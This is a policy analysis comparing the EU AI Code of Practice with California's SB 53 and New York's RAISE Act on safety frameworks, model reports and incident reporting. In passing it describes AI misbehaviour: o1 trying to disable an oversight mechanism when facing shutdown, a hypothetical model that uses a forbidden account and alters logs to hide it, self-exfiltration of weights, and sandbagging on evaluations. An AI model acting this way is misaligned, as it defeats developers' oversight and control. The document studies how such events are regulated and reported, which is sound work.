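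California's list of risks is also shorter. The Code requires risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and the harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes counterparts to the first three dangers but not to manipulation. The legislature also left out the Code's requirements that developers forecast when they will reach the next risk tier and disclose any influence governments have over their decisions.

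The bill's sponsors argued that requiring description asked little more of large companies than they were already doing voluntarily, and left them free to choose their technical standards. A law of this kind also goes out of date less quickly, which matters because the governor had vetoed the previous bill partly because he wanted regulation that could keep pace with the technology. Opponents thought even description was too much to require. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained of "an impractical level of detailed planning and documentation" for risks that it considered speculative.

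A more serious objection is that developers risk a penalty for breaking their own frameworks, so they have a reason to promise little and write vaguely. The July bill had guarded against this by requiring developers to describe their practices "in specific detail", but the signed law omits those words. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the Code, a revised framework must still be state of the art and keep risks acceptable. That protection is limited, because many of the Code's duties depend on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and the signatory is the first to decide what they require.

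### The audit requirement

In July the committee added a yearly independent audit, to begin in 2030. The auditor would have examined whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its protocol and identified any passages too vague to judge compliance against. The developer would have had to give the auditor access to all relevant records, and the audit team would have needed expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of AI models. The auditor would have sent a summary to the Attorney General within 30 days of finishing. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced a penalty of up to $10,000.

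This amendment can't have come from the Code, which doesn't require an outside audit of a signatory's compliance with its framework. Signatories assess their own compliance each year and obtain external assurance only "as appropriate". They must bring in outside experts to test models and, where they lack the expertise themselves, to review security, but those experts don't judge whether the company has followed its framework. The July bill was stricter than the Code on this point, and the committee cited only American sources to justify the amendment.

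The legislature dropped the audit requirement in September, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses gave no reason. Its account of the September text mentions audits only as a feature of SB 1047. SB 53 still requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations, but it does not require the developer to have them check its compliance.

The removal brought California closer to the Code in one respect, since neither now requires an independent audit of the framework. But SB 53 also lacks the Code's yearly self-assessment, in which a signatory must record its own departures from its framework. SB 53 instead requires companies to review each year whether the framework needs updating. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on someone outside the company noticing a breach or someone inside reporting it. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the Attorney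 General, but its new protections cover only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The July bill would have protected employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk.

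## Model reports and assessments of internal use

A developer's safety framework sets out in advance how it will judge its models, and a model report explains how it judged one of them. The Code and SB 53 both require a report when a developer releases a model. In the Code's Model Report, the developer makes its case to a regulator and attaches the evidence. SB 53 requires a public notice, called a transparency report, to which large frontier developers add summaries of their risk assessments.

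### The case a signatory makes to the AI Office

Commitment 7 of the Code requires signatories to justify their decision to release a model. They must explain in detail why they consider the systemic risks acceptable and what safety margin they have allowed. They must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, and say who influenced the decision, including any outside evaluators.

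Most of the remaining contents let the AI Office check this reasoning. Under the Code, the signatory supplies all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It describes every safeguard and its limitations, and attaches any available reports from external evaluators. If it used no external evaluators, it explains why the Code allowed this. It also provides the model's specification, which covers the principles the model should follow, the topics it should refuse and the standing instructions it receives before any user input. The signatory also outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

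The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A signatory that the Office believes is acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim version containing the justification. The public may therefore be using a model for about three weeks before the Office sees the full report. Commitment 7 doesn't require the Office's approval before release.

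A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. Examples include new tools that make the model more capable, a near miss involving a similar model, and better testing methods that cast doubt on earlier results. If the signatory changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that meets the Code's safety criteria.

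Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only a summary of the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level. Signatories needn't publish a summary for a model that qualifies as no more dangerous than an earlier model.

### What California requires at release

A frontier developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, its output modalities (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that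 they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment.

Under SB 53, large frontier developers must also summarize in their model reports their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the risk summaries as required of all frontier developers, but the statute requires them only of large ones.

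Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reads these provisions as a duty to carry out risk assessments. The statute is less direct, since it requires summaries of the assessments a developer conducts under its own framework. In practice, a large developer can hardly avoid assessing its models, because it must describe its approach to assessment and then follow it. However, it largely decides how thorough the assessment is.

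The July version of the bill would have required more disclosure, according to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025). Developers would have had to publish the results of their assessments, not just summaries, and disclose how much access outside testers had and whether the developer restricted what the testers could tell the public or officials. If a release would pose a catastrophic risk, developers would also have had to explain why they were going ahead and what limitations their assessments had. Several of these items have close counterparts in the Code's Model Report, including the reasons for proceeding and the access given to evaluators.

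By 5 September the legislature had removed them. This moved SB 53 away from the Code on the reasons for releasing a model, even though the final Code had been public for eight weeks and the drafters could have copied it. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis of the 5 September text, reprints a letter in which the sponsors still trace clause (c)(3) to the California report's discussion of safety cases. In the signed law, that clause instead lets developers meet the reporting duty with a model card.

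### Model cards and the Code's documentation form

The seven basic items were added to the bill late. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the floor analysis of the 2 September text, describes a single transparency report, which only developers with revenue above $500 million had to publish. Three days later, the bill included a lighter report for frontier developers below that threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among the changes that narrowed the bill, but the change gave smaller frontier developers a duty they didn't have under the 2 September text.

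The nearest European text is the *Model Documentation Form*, which is in the Code's Transparency chapter, not its Safety and Security chapter. Providers can use it to record a model's basic properties, such as its architecture, size, training data and energy use. Each field is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers" (firms that build the model into their own products), and none is marked for the public. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the information (AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025).

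California's drafters could have known the form well. It was already in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025, and the title page of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, as vice-chair for the chapter. Some of the form's contents are older, since the European Commission's *Annex XII*, part of the AI Act, already required providers to tell downstream firms a model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies and release date.

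But developers had been publishing similar information for years in model cards, short documents that accompany a model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), with entries for a model's date, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and where to send questions. Meta's card for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is a typical later example.

| Basic item in SB 53 | Code's *Model Documentation Form* | Meta's Llama 3.1 model card |
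|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | No field | Web links, but no separate entry |
| Way for people to contact the developer | No field; the chapter requires public contact details for the AI Office and downstream firms | Directions for questions and comments |
| Release date | Two dates: first release anywhere and release in the EU | One date |
| Languages supported | No field; language is only an example of how to describe training data | List of languages |
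| Output modalities | Yes, with maximum sizes | Yes |
| Intended uses | Either intended or restricted uses | Yes |
| Restrictions on use | Link to the acceptable use policy | Out-of-scope uses |

Model cards are a closer source for SB 53 than the form is. The Llama card covers supported languages and a contact for ordinary users, both of which the form lacks. SB 53 also omits the form's more distinctive details, such as the second release date and the maximum output size. One card can't prove what the drafters read, but the statute lets developers comply by publishing the required information in a "system card or model card". It also encourages disclosures that match or exceed "industry best practices". The form's drafters may have drawn on model cards too, which would make the cards a common source for both texts.

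The committee said the lighter report was meant to ease the burden on companies with less revenue, and this explains California's two levels of reporting better than imitation of the EU does. The two levels are still a stronger argument for European influence than the items in the report, because the EU also asks for basic documentation from providers generally and a risk report from a smaller group, and California adopted its version after the Code was final. However, the EU bases the fuller requirement on the model, while California bases it on the company's revenue. Every model covered by SB 53 is also above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A small company with such a model would normally owe the AI Office a full Model Report if it signed the Code and sold the model in Europe, though the Code lets smaller firms give less detail. In California it would publish only the seven basic items.

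### Models used inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, for example to write code or test other models. A report due only at release comes too late to warn anyone about the risks of that use.

SB 53 separately requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to see them. The word "any" may weaken the duty, since a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. However, a developer's framework must describe how it assesses these risks, and the developer must follow that framework.

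The Code covers internal use too, but mainly through the signatory's own assessments. Its glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, and signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The term "model" generally includes versions with few or no safeguards, which a company may keep for its own staff. But the Code requires a full assessment only before release and when there are grounds for updating a Model Report, unless earlier tests trigger one sooner.

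The signatory then describes in the Model Report how it has used the model so far, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The AI Office may therefore learn of months of internal use only when the model is released. If the signatory never releases the model, it does not have to write a Model Report. California's summaries would cover that model, so on this point SB 53 requires more regular reporting than the Code.

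The evidence suggests that the clause originated in California. The 8 July text, dated two days before the final Code, required developers to publish their assessments of internal use on a schedule they chose. Its phrase "circumventing oversight mechanisms" came from the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, who based their case for oversight of internal use partly on safety tests of existing models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran one of these tests on OpenAI's o1 model, and OpenAI reported the result in the model's system card. When testers indicated to the model that it would be shut down, it tried to disable an "oversight mechanism" in 5 per cent of trials. The clause's wording may therefore come from OpenAI's system card, by way of the California report. Bommasani and colleagues also pointed out that biosecurity rules apply to research inside laboratories even if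 the results are never released.

The confidential quarterly summaries date from September, and their origin is harder to trace. The Code also has developers send risk information privately to an authority, but the idea wasn't uniquely European. Bommasani and colleagues had accepted that disclosure to a government agency might sometimes be more appropriate than publication. They also noted that under the 2024 Seoul commitments, developers would give further detail to trusted actors, including their home governments. The committee listed the change among the concessions to opponents. None of these texts explains why the summaries are due every three months, and the Code's nearest equivalent is the six-month update for models already on the market.

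### From the regulator's file to a public document

California's reporting duty borrows little from the Code. Both require developers to disclose risk assessment results, safeguards and the role of outside evaluators, but the California report had already recommended disclosing all three, and SB 53 included them before the final Code appeared. The California law omits the Code's more distinctive requirements. A large frontier developer doesn't have to argue that its model's risks are acceptable, supply samples from its tests or outline its plans. It also doesn't have to revise its transparency report when someone discovers a new danger in an unchanged model, although it may have to report an incident.

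The main change is who reads the report. The AI Office receives the Model Report under confidentiality rules, so the Code can call for material that a developer couldn't safely publish, such as sample outputs from tests on biological weapons. SB 53 requires developers to post the transparency report on their websites, with redactions where necessary, and doesn't require them to give any agency a fuller version. Journalists and researchers can read every report, but only with the developer's summary of the evidence.

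The Chamber of Progress, an industry association that opposed the bill, warned that published reports would expose weaknesses to attackers and erode companies' competitive advantage, and that having to justify redactions could reveal secrets. The objection is weaker against the signed law than it was against the July text, which required a detailed account of results and testing. Developers now publish summaries, and they need to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

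SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is the main protection for readers who can't check the evidence. The ban applies to all frontier developers, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that reports honestly on a superficial assessment is therefore unlikely to breach it.

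## Incident reporting in the EU Code and in SB 53

The Code and SB 53 both require developers to report incidents, but they define an incident so differently that a developer could have to report an event to the EU and not to California, or the other way round.

### The AI Act's definition

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to the death of even one person, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An alarming event that leads to none of these harms isn't a serious incident.

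The definition refers to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and not to the models inside them. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), quotes the definition but expressly leaves out reporting by providers of models with systemic risk. Article 55 separately requires those providers to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". It sets no number of days, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has a duty to report but no fixed deadline.

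### Deadlines under Commitment 9

Under Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept fixed deadlines for reporting incidents. The deadline for an initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result of the model's involvement | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
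| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights out of the company | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after the event. The signatory must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. It may miss a deadline only in "exceptional circumstances", a phrase that Commitment 9 doesn't explain.

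The signatory's initial report gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the material that documents the model's role. It also states what the signatory has done or intends to do in response, and what it thinks the authorities should do. The signatory sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Its final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must include a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed. The signatory must also report any related patterns it has noticed in its monitoring, such as data on near misses, and keep its records for at least five years.

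A signatory must look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. It must also tell users and downstream firms about any direct channels for reporting incidents to it or to the authorities. According to MLex (2025), the Commission published a template for incident reports in November 2025. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice.

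### California's critical safety incidents

SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident". In the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, a frontier developer must report when:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
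- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Under SB 53, only deception is reportable before any harm has occurred. The reporting threshold for the other three kinds of incident is also higher than in the EU. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice and one patient died, a signatory to the Code would have to report the death to the AI Office within ten days. A frontier developer would normally not have to report it to California, because the death involved no stolen weights, no loss of control and no risk on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

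The California Senate's summary of the law, published on Wiener's website, makes the reporting duty look broader than it is. It gives "loss of model control" and threats from chemical or biological weapons as examples of what developers must report, without mentioning that the duty applies only once harm has occurred.

Under SB 53, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a qualifying incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but SB 53 doesn't require updates or a root cause analysis. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is only required to review reports from developers.

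If a developer learns that an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services. The statute makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so it is slightly unclear whether a developer that has warned the police must also file with the office, though the text does not expressly excuse it from doing so.

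### Where the 15 days came from

The 15-day reporting period appeared in Europe before it appeared in SB 53. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) did not include it and left signatories to judge what counted as undue delay in each case. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* introduced periods of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days in March 2025. According to the draft, stakeholders had asked for clearer timelines, and the new periods adapt the rules in Article 73 of the AI Act for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring.

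Article 73 allows up to 15 days in general, 10 after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code's drafters added the five-day period for cybersecurity breaches. When the 15-day period was added to SB 53 on 8 July 2025, it had been in EU law since 2024 and in a public draft of the Code for almost four months.

The closest American texts, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, gave developers a different deadline of 72 hours, and the California report proposed none. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted at the time that California's period was longer than New York's. Wiener did not reuse the 72-hour deadline from SB 1047, his own earlier bill, and the AI Act is an obvious place to look for the source of the new one.

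Still, the match is weak evidence of borrowing, because 15-day deadlines are common in regulation. American drug makers, for example, have 15 days to report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration. The California report also took its term "adverse event" from medicine.

The two schemes also apply the 15-day period differently. In the EU, it is the longest period allowed, and the Code sets shorter ones for deaths, cybersecurity breaches and attacks on infrastructure. The July version of SB 53 applied it to every incident, including any that killed more than 100 people. The Code's third draft listed the shorter periods alongside the 15-day one, so anyone copying from it would have seen them. The sponsors may have kept only the longest period for simplicity, but it is just as plausible that they wanted to ask less of developers than the vetoed bill had, and chose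 a longer period without looking at foreign rules.

No source proves any of these explanations. In September, the California Legislature kept the 15-day deadline but changed other parts of the scheme, including who would receive the reports, which had previously gone to the Attorney General. The 24-hour rule is easier to trace because the committee proposed it in July and justified it by comparison with New York.

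### How the drafts treated theft, loss of control and deception

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident as of 8 July, two days before the final Code was published. That version already included all four kinds of incident, but described them more broadly.

| Event | Second draft of the Code | Third draft, March 2025 | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Final Code, 10 July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
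|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Not listed | Report within 5 days | Reportable even without harm | Report within 5 days | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Not listed | Not listed, unless the model copies out its own weights | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Not listed, unless the model copies out its own weights or the result is a listed harm | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
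| Deception of the developer | Not listed | Not listed | Reportable if it happens outside a test | Not listed | Reportable if it happens outside a test and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

Theft is the strongest candidate of the three for borrowing from the Code, but the idea more likely came from SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill. The Code's third draft made theft reportable without any further harm, and SB 53 did the same four months later. Both texts use the word "exfiltration", but this is a standard term in computer security. SB 1047 had already listed the theft or escape of a model's weights, and unauthorised access to them, as safety incidents in 2024. SB 53 also begins its clause with "unauthorized access", which the Code's clause lacks. No source proves that SB 53's drafters took the idea from the earlier bill.

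SB 53 omits the Code's distinctive term "(self-)exfiltration", which covers a model that copies its own weights out of the company as well as theft by people. A drafter working from the Code might well have kept the term, particularly in a bill concerned with models that escape control.

SB 53 can't have taken loss of control and deception from the Code's list of reportable events, because neither was on that list in the second draft, the third draft or the final text. The Code treats loss of control mainly as a risk that signatories must assess in advance. Its glossary defines deception to include behaviour such as a model detecting that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforming, but this definition doesn't create a duty to report.

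The California report is the most plausible source of SB 53's concept of deception. It discussed deceptive behaviour and relied on tests of existing models, such as Apollo Research's test of o1. SB 53's exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" fits that background, because developers would otherwise have to report the results of such tests. But the report did not recommend a reporting category for deception, and no source proves that the clause came from it.

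The legislature narrowed SB 53's definition in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, and said it limited certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The change moved SB 53 further from the Code on theft, eight weeks after the Code's final version had appeared. The new condition on deception also suggests an American model, SB 1047, which had covered only incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. The September text covers deception only if it demonstrates an increased catastrophic risk.

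### Stolen weights

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and has a model on the market that both regimes cover. On 1 March it discovers that intruders have copied the model's weights. Nobody has been harmed.

The developer must send the AI Office an initial report by 6 March, with a copy to national authorities where applicable. If it hasn't resolved the incident, its first update is due by 3 April. The developer may have trouble deciding when such a theft is resolved, because it can't be sure of recovering every copy.

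The Code lists "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights as a reportable breach, and the brackets show that this includes theft by outsiders. A signatory would therefore have only weak grounds for disputing its duty to report stolen weights. It could point out that the Code's glossary gives the AI Act's definitions priority over competing interpretations, and that Article 3(49) of the Act doesn't mention cybersecurity. But the loss of such a valuable asset could count as serious harm to property, which the Act's definition includes. The signatory could also argue that the Code's deadlines apply where a model's "involvement" led to a breach, and that a stolen model may have done nothing to cause the theft. A provider that hasn't signed the Code would have more room to argue, since only the Act's definition binds it.

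Under SB 53, a developer whose model is stolen has to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If somebody uses the stolen model in an attack that injures people, and the developer discovers this on 1 June, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services by 16 June.

The September change also weakened the 24-hour rule. Suppose the developer learned on 2 March that the thieves were about to use the model in an attack on a hospital. The danger would be imminent, but the rule wouldn't apply because the theft wouldn't yet be a critical safety incident. It would have applied if the legislature had adopted the committee's proposed emergency rule and kept the broader July definition. The developer would probably call the police anyway, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to.

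### A model that deceives its developer's monitoring

Suppose the same developer uses an unreleased model to write software inside the company. The model uses an account it isn't allowed to use, then alters the activity log so that the monitoring system doesn't detect this. Nobody had set this up as a test. An engineer finds the altered log on 1 March, before any damage occurs.

California's rules could require a report by 16 March. The model used a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring, and did so outside an evaluation, but a report is due only if the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer has to make that judgment first. It might conclude that the model was taking a shortcut in a routine task and that no report is due. Another developer might reason that a model able to hide its actions from its monitors could also hide preparations for a cyberattack.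 SB 53 contains no test for choosing between these views. Under the July text, the developer would not have had to make this judgment, because any such deception outside a test was reportable.

If the developer does report, it must state that the incident was associated with internal use. It would have to contact an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it found that the model's behaviour posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

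The developer would not have to file an incident report with the AI Office, however worrying it found the episode. The deception led to none of the harms in Article 3(49) and to no cybersecurity breach of the kind the Code lists, assuming the use of the forbidden account was too minor to count as one. If the model had copied its weights to an outside server or attacked another company's network, the developer would have had five days to report it.

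This model is unreleased, so the developer has no Model Report to update. The AI Office may never learn of the deception unless the developer releases the model. If the model were already on the market, the episode could oblige the developer to update its Model Report and give the Office access within five business days of approving the update.

### What becomes public

Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 requires developers to publish their incident reports. In California the reports are exempt from the public records law. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. Under Commitment 9 of the EU Code, reports go only to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

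If a company describes an incident publicly but doesn't disclose its filing, readers can't tell whether it reported the incident to a regulator or whether it met the deadline. California's first official summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will cover the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, but in anonymised and aggregated form, so readers may not be able to match a report to a company.

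## How New York came to adopt California's text

The clearest copying among these laws is in the amended RAISE Act, whose drafters copied from California's law. Any resemblance between New York's law and the Code could come from the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the Californian text that replaced most of that bill, or the Code itself.

### The bill that passed in June 2025

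The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contains the text that both houses passed on 12 June, four weeks before the Commission published the final Code. It applied to "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, where the computing for the final training run cost over $100 million at average American cloud prices.

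The bill also covered some cheaper models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model counted if its computing cost more than $5 million. This provision had a limited effect, because a company whose only spending was $6 million on a distilled model would still have fallen short of the $100 million total.

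Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol describing protections against "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Harm counted only if it involved a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The protocol also had to cover cybersecurity, describe the testing procedure "in detail" and name the senior staff responsible for compliance.

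The developer had to publish a redacted copy of its protocol and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. If either office asked, the developer had to show it the full protocol, except for anything federal law required it to withhold. The developer also had to review the protocol every year and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

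The bill's strictest clause banned any deployment of a frontier model that would pose "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes this as a ban on models that the developer itself had judged too dangerous. But the clause did not depend on the developer's judgement, so the Attorney General could have disputed that judgement and asked a court for an injunction. "Deploy" also included a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so the ban could have applied to a model that the developer never released.

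A large developer had 72 hours to report a "safety incident", counted from when it learned of the incident or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Known critical harm always qualified. Four other kinds of event qualified if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request
- the theft, escape or accidental release of model weights, or unauthorised access to them
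- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model

Nearly everything in the New York bill has an American precedent in the vetoed SB 1047, including the protocol, the $100 million cost test, the 72-hour deadline and the ban on dangerous releases. New York's drafters could have read the Code's first three drafts, but they aren't needed to explain the bill's main provisions.

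The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, contained neither independent audits nor whistleblower protections, although some accounts say it did. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), for example, lists both among the clauses that the 2026 amendment removed. According to MultiState, the legislature had taken both out before the bill passed. Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, explained that state labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section. The California committee cited the RAISE Act as a precedent for audits in July 2025, after New York's legislature had passed it without them.

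### How the sponsors used the Code

By August the bill was waiting for Governor Hochul's decision, and leading developers had begun to sign the Code. The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, responded on 21 August with a joint statement, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (Gounardes, 2025). Opponents had told them that rules like theirs were bad for business or impossible for developers to follow. The sponsors said the decision by Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to sign showed that this "was always a lie".

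This is a fairly strong argument that compliance is feasible. A company that has agreed to write a safety framework for the EU can hardly claim that it can't write one for New York. The Code also bars signatories from releasing models whose risks they judge unacceptable, so even New York's ban had some precedent in what the companies had accepted.

The argument does less to show that companies were willing to accept such rules. The statement stressed that they had signed the Code voluntarily, but the AI Act's duties bound them whether they signed or not. Their signatures also didn't show that they would accept New York's 72-hour deadline for every kind of incident, since the Code allows up to 15 days for some.

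In the statement, the sponsors used the Code to urge Hochul to sign the bill, which had passed ten weeks earlier. They proposed no changes and did not claim that any clause came from Europe, so the statement is not evidence that anyone drafted from the Code. Their background notes quoted the International AI Safety Report and the California report's warning that the opportunity for effective governance might not last, so they were relying on some of the same expert work as California's drafters.

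### Hochul's rewrite

Hochul asked for the changes and used the chapter amendment to propose a different law. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, with the same 15-day deadline. She treated it as her best offer, and the talks appeared to reach a stalemate. MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused California's text.

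Lawmakers won some changes to Governor Hochul's proposal, and she signed the bill on 19 December 2025. In her approval memorandum, she objected that the June bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She also promised there "AI frameworks with standardized criteria" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025).

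Her complaint had some basis. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, whereas the June bill defined its protocol more loosely. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also finds the old protocol less prescriptive about governance and mitigation. But a demand for clearer drafting doesn't explain why the ban on dangerous releases was removed, since the legislature could have defined the ban more precisely.

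Hochul said that the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and creates a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment because it reduced the differences between state laws. A week before Hochul signed the law, President Trump had signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), and Hochul contrasted the two states' action with the federal government's delay. The final Code had been public for five months by then, but Hochul described the law as aligned with California's.

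Gounardes introduced the agreed changes in January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the June bill's main article. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

The wording confirms what Hochul said. New York's legislative findings now repeat California's description of frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice. They also name wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI, an example that suits California better than New York. The new list of framework subjects includes the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase New York took from SB 53, which had taken it from the California experts' report.

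### The three texts compared

| | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework: who writes it | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Framework: contents | Safety and security protocol covering protections, cybersecurity, testing and responsible staff | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | How the developer "handles" the same ten subjects, "in detail" |
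| Framework: who sees it | Public and state agencies see a redacted copy; agencies can request the rest | Public sees a redacted copy | Same as SB 53, but the new office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks |
| Release decision | No deployment if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer describes how it reviews risks and safeguards | Same as SB 53 |
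| Model report | None, but the developer keeps records of tests | Public transparency report; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Same as SB 53 |
| Internal use | No separate report | Summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on another schedule the developer communicates | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule |
| Incidents: what counts | Critical harm, or listed events that demonstrate an increased risk of it | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as SB 53 |
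| Incidents: deadline | 72 hours from knowledge or reasonable belief | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Incidents: who receives reports | Attorney General and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

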